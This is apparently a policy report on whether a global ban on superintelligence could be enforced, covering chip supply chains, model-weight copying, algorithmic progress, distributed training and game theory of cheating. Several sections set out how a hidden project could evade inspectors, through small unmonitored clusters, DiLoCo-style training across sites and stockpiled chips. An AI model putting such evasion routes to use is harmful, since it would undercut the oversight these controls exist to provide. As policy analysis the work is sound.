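Hagendorff doubts that this protection lasts. As tools and manuals improve, a given task requires less and less skill, which Hagendorff calls "deskilling". OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 as too dangerous, while other organisations put text generators online for anyone to use. One company's restraint therefore achieves little unless its competitors also hold back. Unlike voluntary norms, a law could bind all the competitors in one country, but it would not bind those abroad.

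### The request to pause cryptography research

Late in 2026 the US government reportedly tried to slow a line of AI research because of what it might reveal. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

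*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the administration asked for a pause, that it is unclear whether every company agreed, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports of such a request on 8 December.

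In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

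They defended continued research by citing an article published the day before, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026). Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use. But she opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.

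Goldwasser's argument deals with rivals who make the discovery themselves, and is weaker against theft, which the officials reportedly feared. A pause keeps China from getting an attack it would otherwise have stolen, but mostly delays defenders if Chinese researchers are about to find the attack anyway. The two American companies reached their findings separately, which favours her view. But they have similar resources and belong to the same research community, so their success doesn't show how soon anyone else could follow.

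Earlier secrets in cryptography lasted for very different periods. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, worked out a new way of encrypting messages, which three academics in Massachusetts rediscovered in 1977. By 1974, IBM researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for attacking ciphers. They kept it quiet after discussions with the NSA, and outside researchers did not publish it until about 15 years later. However, few people worked on cryptography in the 1970s, and they did not have AI to help them.

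Even a short delay is useful when someone is working on a fix. The cryptographic findings need to stay secret only until banks, governments and websites have changed their systems. Knowledge of how to build superintelligence would have to stay secret until someone found a way to make it safe, and nobody knows how long that would take.

### Would American law treat model weights as speech?

A US law against publishing open weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that block speech before it is published. The *Progressive* order was a prior restraint, and the government abandoned the case before a higher court could rule on it.

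The closest precedents concern computer code. In Bernstein's case, the appeals court held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. It added that it was not declaring all software to be speech. The ruling has little formal force because the court withdrew it for the rehearing that never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges must also consider what the code does.

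The DeCSS case shows how much that qualification can matter. In 2001 the appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld the order against *2600*, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock discs rather than any idea it expressed. For such restrictions, judges ask whether the law serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and whether it burdens much more speech than that purpose requires.

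Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does. People don't write them and can't read them the way they read a program, and most people who download them want to run the model. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and others study them to learn how models work. In a 2011 case about pharmacy records, the Supreme Court also said that creating and sharing information is speech.

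A court might well give published model weights some First Amendment protection and still uphold a narrow ban on releasing models with specified dangerous abilities. National security would help the government's case. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, but upheld the law anyway. A law against models that express disfavoured opinions would be much harder to defend.

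The US government has so far avoided the hardest case, which is restricting model weights that are already public. Its January 2025 export rule would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but it exempted published weights. The next administration dropped the rule in May.

A ban on training would raise less of a free speech problem because it would stop companies from making the weights at all. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban on publishing better AI methods, which would be harder to justify because a research paper is plainly speech. The government would probably have to convince a court that a paper about algorithms could be as dangerous as the hydrogen bomb article was said to be.

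## Which parts of AI spread like information, and which can be controlled like goods?

Building an advanced AI model takes chips, factories to make them, a data centre to run them in, and researchers who know the right methods. The product is a file of weights. Some of these are among the hardest things in the world to make, while others can be copied in minutes.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to halt AI development before they decide they want to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. MIRI favours an international ban, but much of the paper is about how one could fail.

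| Part of AI | Copying it | Hiding it | Moving it | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Probably over a decade | Very hard | Very hard | Probably over a decade |
| Chips | Only a factory can make more | Easy in tens, hard in tens of thousands | Easy to ship | Easy while factories keep producing |
| Data centres | Slow and expensive | Hard if they are large | Hard, but customers can use them from abroad | As fast as chips and power allow |
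| Weights | Minutes or hours | Easy, on a disk | Easy, over the internet | Easy from any surviving copy |
| Methods | Minutes | Easy | Easy, in a paper or a person's head | Others can rediscover them |
| Researchers | Years of training | Hard for well-known ones | They can emigrate | Students, and increasingly AI |

### Chips, factories and data centres

Very few companies can make AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, describes the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Two or three other companies make most of the fast memory the chips need.

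Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce the whole supply chain. China has started to build its own, but Huawei is still far behind Nvidia.

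Chips are harder to control once they leave the factory, especially when few are in one place. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Each chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so hundreds of thousands of them use as much as a small city and give off heat that satellites can detect. A government could put a data centre inside a mountain, but it would still have to bring in the power. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, a US military bunker in Colorado. Its diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips, and by the book's rough calculation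 they would burn about a tanker truck of fuel every day. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would need 20 trucks a day.

Most of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres, which makes a ban easier to enforce. But Barnett points out that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not on their share of the total. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) put the stock of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors found 99 per cent of that, they would still miss 157,000, enough to train a leading model if someone could gather them in one place. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they leave no reliable sales records. However, AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, so the hidden stock would gradually become useless if governments controlled all new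 production.

### Weights

A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second could send them in about 37 hours, and a one-gigabit connection in a little over two.

Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. During training, developers normally spread many copies of the weights over different chips and save earlier versions. They could also make a copy before inspectors arrived. Even a government that had deleted everything could not convince its rivals that it had. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments should prevent such models from being trained.

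The MIRI draft shows how much easier it is to restrict training a model than running one. It would let people keep unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a one-terabyte model. If someone leaked the weights of a dangerous model of that size, anyone with about $500,000 of hardware could run it without inspectors knowing the cluster existed. To prevent this, governments would have to monitor far smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find.

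### Methods and the people who know them

Methods include ways of designing a model, training it, and choosing and preparing its data. Researchers publish many of them, and employees who leave a company may take its secret methods with them.

The people who can improve these methods are much scarcer than the documents describing them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to the most advanced models. David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. A government would struggle to recruit many such people into a secret project without anyone noticing their absence. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and some could become experts during a long ban.

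AI could also take over AI research. Barnett warns that restricting human researchers would then achieve far less, because a copied model file could do some of their work. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests this shift has begun. The scarcity of experts is therefore a weaker obstacle than when Scher and colleagues counted them in 2025.

Barnett rates how easily governments could reverse each kind of failure. If a country refuses inspections, it can change its mind later. If chips spread too widely, governments would struggle to collect them. Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo progress in methods, or the creation or release of a dangerous model.

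### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. They don't expect any government to adopt it soon. The draft's rules cover both the physical parts of AI and the knowledge behind it.

The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval, and smaller ones would need no oversight. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models.

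These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the maximum compute, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, a hundred times the maximum. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the draft with other proposals, including one with a ceiling of 10^25 and two with a ceiling of 10^27, so supporters of a limit disagree by a factor of 1,000 about where it should be.

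To enforce the training limits, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 16 partly by calculating what such a cluster could do. Sixteen H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic speed, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, notes that 16 is twice the number Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in their book. Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold might have to be lowered to eight.

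Inspectors at the declared sites would check what the chips were doing. Training a model currently requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so slow cables could limit a site to running existing models.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy the chips or the machines that make them. Members would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy the machines, because otherwise a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

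These rules all restrict objects or what people do with them, but the draft's limits on research restrict knowledge itself. They would cover ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better designs or production methods for AI chips. Countries could not allow anyone to fund, publish or teach this research. A professor who explained a prohibited method in a lecture would break the rules even if nobody present had access to AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

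Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they include it because better methods would undermine the limits on chips. They cite the American secrecy rule behind the *Progressive* case as a precedent, and acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether it is constitutional. The United States and China would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. According to the draft's commentary, a few researchers with ordinary computers might still escape notice.

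The draft is therefore both a control on goods and a ban on knowledge. The chip rules can rely on a few large, visible suppliers. The research rules face the same difficulties that governments have had in suppressing books and weapon designs. But a ban on publishing could slow the field, because its researchers mostly want legal jobs and credit for their work.

### How better methods would erode the chip limit

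Suppose that a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and that a hidden project has one unmonitored cluster of 16. The project has 6,250 times too little computing power. If researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power, that gap shrinks every year. With the training time fixed, the number of years until it closes is:

years = log(gap) / log(annual improvement)

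An annual improvement of 3 means that each year the same ability takes a third as much computing power as the year before. The table also shows the case where the system initially needs only 10,000 chips.

| Annual improvement | Years until 16 chips are enough, starting from 100,000 | Starting from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 19 | 14 |
| 3-fold | 8 | 6 |
| 10-fold | 4 | 3 |
| 20-fold | 3 | 2 |
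| 60-fold | 2 | 1.6 |

If governments cut the chip limit from 16 to 8, the gap would double, but at a 3-fold annual improvement that would delay the hidden project by less than eight months. Slowing the research would delay it far more. If a ban cut the annual improvement from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, 16 chips would become enough in about 22 years instead of eight. This is the best argument for the draft's limits on research, but a long ban would then depend heavily on those limits, which are the hardest part to enforce.

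The project could also train for four times as long, which would cut the number of chips it needs to a quarter and could let it succeed about 15 months earlier at the 3-fold rate. But nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take. If it takes a million chips, success would come about two years later at the same rate.

Barnett thinks governments would need at least some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Most of the table suggests less urgency, but it covers only hidden clusters. Better methods would also improve the models that companies train legally, just below the limit, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

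### Why estimates of progress differ

Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The lower figure comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study covers pre-training, when a model learns general patterns from large amounts of data.

The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the further training that can, for example, turn a general model into one that reasons through a problem. For each level of ability, the analysis measures how fast the smallest amount of computing power used to reach that level fell. The median result is a 16-fold improvement a year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold. The final estimate for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure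 is between 2 and 200.

That method measures how little computing power developers need to match an ability that someone has already achieved. They can do this partly by training a new model on the output of a better one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities for 3 per cent of the computing power. If a ban had stopped everyone from building superintelligence, a hidden project would have no superintelligent model to learn from, so the fastest estimates probably overstate how quickly it could build one.

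Epoch AI's best guess is a 10-fold improvement a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The data are poor because companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, and models soon reach the top scores on the tests that researchers use to compare them over time. The 2024 study also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. A researcher who worked on that study and wrote the Epoch AI article accepts that correcting this assumption could lower the study's growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

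Some methods also help large projects much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that AI training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then took to train. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computing power, and all of them together made training less than 10 times as efficient. Even with other improvements from published studies added, the total gain at small scales was below 100 times.

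They then compared two language model designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which most current models use. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power. In their extrapolation to 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If small projects gain less, the chip limit could last much longer. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would take about 21 years for 16 chips to be enough. A later analysis, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach), puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data stay the same.

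But Gundlach and colleagues tested small scales, far below what the draft would leave unmonitored. Their experiments used at most about 10^18 operations. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could perform about 10^23 in three months, 100,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues themselves expect large gains at 10^23, although they extrapolated a long way to reach that conclusion. Their work is a good reason to doubt that every saving made by a large company would carry over to a hidden cluster, but it doesn't show that progress there would be only 1.5-fold.

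Their result also suggests that limits on chips would slow progress in methods. If many gains appear only in large training runs, researchers who can't do large runs will find and confirm fewer of them. But Barnett found earlier that about half of 36 improvements were possible with eight H100s, which suggests that a good deal of progress would continue.

The 3-fold rate is a reasonable cautious assumption for planning a ban, and 10-fold is plausible. At those rates, a limit of 16 chips without controls on research would work for between four and eight years. That would be valuable if governments needed a few years to make AI safe, but it is much less than the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind.

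### Training across many sites

A hidden project could also link many small clusters. Gathering 100,000 chips in groups of 16 would take 6,250 clusters and cost about $3 billion. If better methods cut the number of chips needed by a factor of three each year, then after four years the project would need only about 1,235 chips, or 77 clusters.

Chips working on the same model must keep exchanging their results, which is slow over ordinary home connections. The simplest method would take 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way, according to Epoch AI. A method called DiLoCo greatly reduces the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine what they have learned. This makes training less efficient, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation to reach the same result.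 The project with 6,250 clusters would therefore need several times as many clusters.

Large companies have made the technique work over longer distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, across four regions of the United States. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, well below the 25 gigabits a second that the MIRI draft uses as one sign that separate machines form a single cluster. The draft also counts any chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so this arrangement would still be illegal if it were unmonitored, but inspectors would have to notice it.

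In late 2025, the largest projects that train AI over the public internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models. Such projects were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models, but Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade.

But they don't need to catch up to break the MIRI limit. The largest active network Epoch AI found, Templar, performed about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second. At that speed it would reach 10^24 operations in 13 days. Folding@home, a volunteer project in which people lent their computers for medical research, was almost three times as fast at its peak. Both recruited participants openly, which an illegal project could not do. A state or a rich company could avoid recruiting by owning all the clusters, but it would have to buy and hide thousands of chips.

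Barnett suggests several responses, including a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters, which the draft already contains. Governments could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled group might disguise it. They could lower the chip limit, but that would require more intrusive searches. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) agrees that distributed training could undermine some assumptions behind controls on computing power, but argues that export controls would still matter. That is plausible, because a distributed project still needs about as many chips as a central one, and usually more.

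### What happened when the government cut off drug ingredients

Controls on the chemicals used to make illegal drugs resemble controls on AI chips. Illegal laboratories make methamphetamine from chemicals such as ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. Governments restrict the sale of these chemicals, called precursors, in the hope that controlling a few suppliers is easier than policing many laboratories and users.

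The best-known test came in 1995, when US authorities shut down two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. They found no clear sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

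The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and treatment admissions had nearly returned to their old levels within 18 months. The sudden drop is good evidence that a chokepoint can work even in a drug market, and the recovery shows how quickly illegal producers can find another source of a common chemical.

Later controls also changed who made the drug more than how much people took. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) found that state laws restricting medicines that contained the precursors cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent, but it found no evidence that consumption changed. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime and foreign groups became more involved in the Czech market, which small producers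 had dominated, after similar rules were introduced. Non-fatal poisonings did not clearly fall.

### Could anyone replace the chip factories as quickly?

A methamphetamine producer who lost one supplier could look for another, because chemical companies in several countries already made the same ingredients. An AI developer who lost access to TSMC would have few alternatives. The main one is China's factories, which could not come close to replacing TSMC's output within 18 months. Building a complete new supply chain would probably take more than a decade. TSMC and ASML are also large legal businesses with other customers, so they have much more to lose from secret sales than a rogue chemical supplier does.

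A cut in chip production would take effect more slowly than a cut in the supply of drug ingredients, though, because chips last for years while illegal laboratories soon use up their ingredients. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Production controls would therefore do little at first unless inspectors also found and monitored the chips already in use.

AI developers who couldn't get enough chips would most likely make up for it with better methods. If methods improved 3-fold a year, an AI project would need about four-fifths fewer chips after 18 months, the time the methamphetamine market took to recover. If they improved 10-fold a year, it would need 97 per cent fewer. A ban could keep new chip factories from opening for a decade and still fail within that time if it did not also slow research into better methods.

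## Who would break an AI ban, and how much evasion could it survive?

Drug laws apply to hundreds of millions of users and a vast number of dealers, while a ban on training the most advanced AI models would at first apply to only a few companies and governments. Each government could police companies in its own territory but would have much less power over other governments.

### Companies at home and governments abroad

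| Possible violator | How many | How easy to find | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug users | Hundreds of millions | Hard, because they act in private | Local police |
| Drug dealers | Very many, and others soon replace them | Easy to catch some, hard to catch most | Local police |
| Leading AI companies | A few | Easy, because of their large sites and staffs | Their own government |
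| Governments | A few | Large sites are visible, small ones are not | Only other governments |
| Small hidden groups | Few or none now, more if methods improve | Hard | Local police, if their government cooperates |

A company that broke the law at home would risk losing its buildings, bank accounts and owners' money. It would also struggle to keep its project secret, because a staff of several hundred would probably include someone willing to report it. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares putting auditors inside AI companies to the US practice of stationing two government inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

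Leading AI companies are harder to replace than drug dealers, but others could replace them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years. So even perfect enforcement in one country would gain little time unless others joined.

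No police force can make governments obey a ban, so Scher proposes sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes, such as those the United Nations has imposed on North Korea, with sabotage or military force as a last resort. Both have been used against Iran's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet cyberattack destroyed centrifuges, and the United States and Israel bombed nuclear sites in 2025. But North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and an attack on data centres in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. These methods work best against weak countries, while the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, the two strongest.

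Scher worries that the United States and China would each hide some chips and assign some of their best scientists to a secret project. Each might do this even without wanting superintelligence, as insurance in case the other was cheating. A year's warning of inspections would give both time to prepare a hidden site.

### How much evasion is too much

A law that ended 95 per cent of drug use would be a triumph. Even at its most effective, Prohibition probably cut drinking by about 70 per cent. But if one successful project would be a catastrophe, the share of projects that a ban stops is a poor measure of its success. What matters is the chance that no project succeeds. If N projects try and the authorities stop each one with probability d, then:

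chance that none succeeds = d^N

| Number of attempts | d = 0.95 | d = 0.99 | d = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |

Reducing the number of attempts can help as much as catching a larger share of them. At d = 0.95, going from 50 attempts to five raises the chance of catching every one from 8 to 77 per cent. Chip controls are therefore valuable even if some chips get past them, because they limit how many groups can try. But if five groups tried every year, a ban would still face 50 attempts in a decade, and more if falling compute needs let new groups try.

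The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so that stopping or missing one project doesn't change the odds for the others, but in practice they would probably be linked. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that inspectors can stop every project, and a 50 per cent chance that they have a blind spot and can stop only 90 per cent. On average they stop 95 per cent, but the chance that none of 50 projects gets through is just over 50 per cent, rather than the 8 per cent the formula gives. Other links could make a breach more likely, because violators could learn from each other's mistakes and many simultaneous attempts could overwhelm the inspectors.

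The formula also assumes that every project that escapes the authorities builds superintelligence. If only one in five of those projects could do so, the chance that all 50 attempts fail at d = 0.95 would rise from 8 to about 61 per cent.

Nobody has good estimates of d or N. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities detect a quarter of chip smuggling. That would be far too low a value for d, but a large project would need many shipments, a building and a staff, and each would give investigators another chance to find it.

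### The vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the best-known general account of technologies that a single actor could use to cause disaster. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that drawing it would almost certainly lead to devastation unless the world first left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

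- governments can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal
- the world has no reliable way to make governments cooperate when their vital interests are at stake
- people and governments have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, without plutonium or enriched uranium. He suggests most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb. But if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

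Bostrom contrasts both weapons with a severe form of global warming, in which millions of polluters each do a little damage. It is tolerable if a few polluters "slip through the cracks", as it is with drug users. Superintelligence is more like the disease, where it would be unacceptable for even one country to leave its citizens unsupervised.

Deterrence can't fully solve such a problem, because some people would accept any punishment. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone. If one person is enough, halving a large number of such people changes little.

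Superintelligence could be dangerous even if nobody wanted destruction, since an overconfident developer might build it by mistake. The possible culprits therefore include more people than Bostrom's would-be destroyers, although most of them currently lack the means. Bostrom's remedy is much stronger domestic policing and global governance, and he says little about the dangers of either. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but insists that nobody should be confident it is false. His argument shows how strict a ban on a black-ball technology would have to be, but not that superintelligence is such a technology.

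### What delay is worth

Someone who expects every ban to fail eventually may still want one. Bostrom argues that even if people will invent everything that can be invented, the order of invention matters, because a defence is most useful if it arrives before the weapon it protects against. A few years' delay could give researchers time to find a way to make superintelligence safe.

Suppose that researchers have a 10 per cent chance of finding such a method each year, and that without a ban someone has a 30 per cent chance each year of building a lethal superintelligence. If the method counts as arriving in time when both happen in the same year, the chance that it arrives in time is:

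0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30 − 0.10 × 0.30) = 27%

If a leaky ban reduced the yearly danger from 30 to 5 per cent, that chance would rise to 69 per cent. If nobody ever found a safe method, the ban would still be certain to fail eventually, but it would extend the average time before disaster from a little over three years to 20.

This benefit would shrink if the ban slowed safety research. Researchers might learn less if they could not study more advanced models. If the ban also cut their yearly chance of success from 10 to 2 per cent, they would have a 29 per cent chance of finding the method in time, hardly better than with no ban. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

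Delay also has drawbacks besides the lost scientific and economic progress that Castro objects to. If only cautious developers obeyed, less cautious ones could take the lead. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that leaders who suspect a rival's secret project is close to success may have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. A ban that ended that way could leave both sides rushing, with little time for the safety work the delay was supposed to allow.

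### The economic reward for cheating

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the rewards of advanced AI would give governments strong reasons to avoid, remove or get round any limits. They give about even odds that, by the end of the century, AI that can do most human work will make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year. Ten years of growth at 30 per cent would make a country's economy almost 14 times as large, while ten years at 3 per cent would make it about a third larger. Better AI could also bring an overwhelming military advantage.

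They therefore expect limits on AI to work less like the regulation of nuclear power than like nuclear arms control, which did not stop new countries from getting the bomb. They think regulation could delay AI's effect on growth but is unlikely to block it. But they allow that large, visible failures of AI systems might frighten governments into acting.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, according to Bostrom, and no terrorist group or other private organisation is believed to have had them. That is a fairly good record for most purposes, but advocates of a ban would count each of the nine as a catastrophe if the technology were superintelligence.

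The economic reward gives a government more reason to leave an agreement openly than to cheat in secret, because it could hardly automate its whole economy without other countries noticing. A secret project would make more sense for a government that wanted a military advantage, or that planned to reveal its AI once nobody could stop it. In either case, the reward depends on the AI doing what its owners want.

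### Would cheating be suicidal?

Scher argues that a government would have no reason to cheat on a ban if it believed that building a superintelligence it couldn't control would kill everyone, including its own people. Scher contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which give the country that builds them an advantage over its enemies.

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, helps to show when this works. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is true only when the risk is low. Let W be the value of winning the race safely and D the loss from a catastrophe, both measured against a world where nobody builds superintelligence. If the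 other side isn't building, cheating pays only when the chance of catastrophe is below:

W / (W + D)

Above the threshold, neither side wants to be the first to cheat. The threshold is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

A government that is sure its rival is building superintelligence still has a reason to build it too. In the post's model, the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever wins, so staying out only gives up the chance of winning. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call such a situation a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer restraint but each needs good evidence that the other is holding back.

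Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for a race to AI that can do most or all of the thinking that matters to economies and armies. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse or war. A careful country has a chance x of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a careful rival is worthwhile if:

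(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the left side is 20. If c is 10, both countries accelerate. If c is 30, each prefers to be careful if the other is. But the model assumes that one of the countries will build the AI, so it is better evidence about agreements to slow down than about a ban.

The conduct of AI company heads is a partial test of the self-destruction argument. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10 to 25 per cent, yet his company continues to build more advanced models. Elon Musk calls AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has suggested that he takes part in the race because it would go on without him. Their behaviour shows that believing in the danger isn't enough to make people stop while others continue. It is weak evidence of whether they would cheat on a ban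 that everyone else was obeying.

### When rivals see the risk differently

The self-destruction argument is weaker if governments disagree about the danger. Suppose two governments both think catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, but one puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 2 per cent. The first expects to lose by building superintelligence. The second expects a gain worth 80 per cent of a safe victory, so it has a strong reason to cheat. If the first expects the second to cheat, the LessWrong model implies that it should build as well. A ban could therefore fail because one important government isn't worried enough. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits such differences in perception.

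Leaders may also value victory more than the example assumes. One commenter on the LessWrong post says a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. If that made victory as good as catastrophe was bad, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 50 per cent before cheating stopped being worthwhile.

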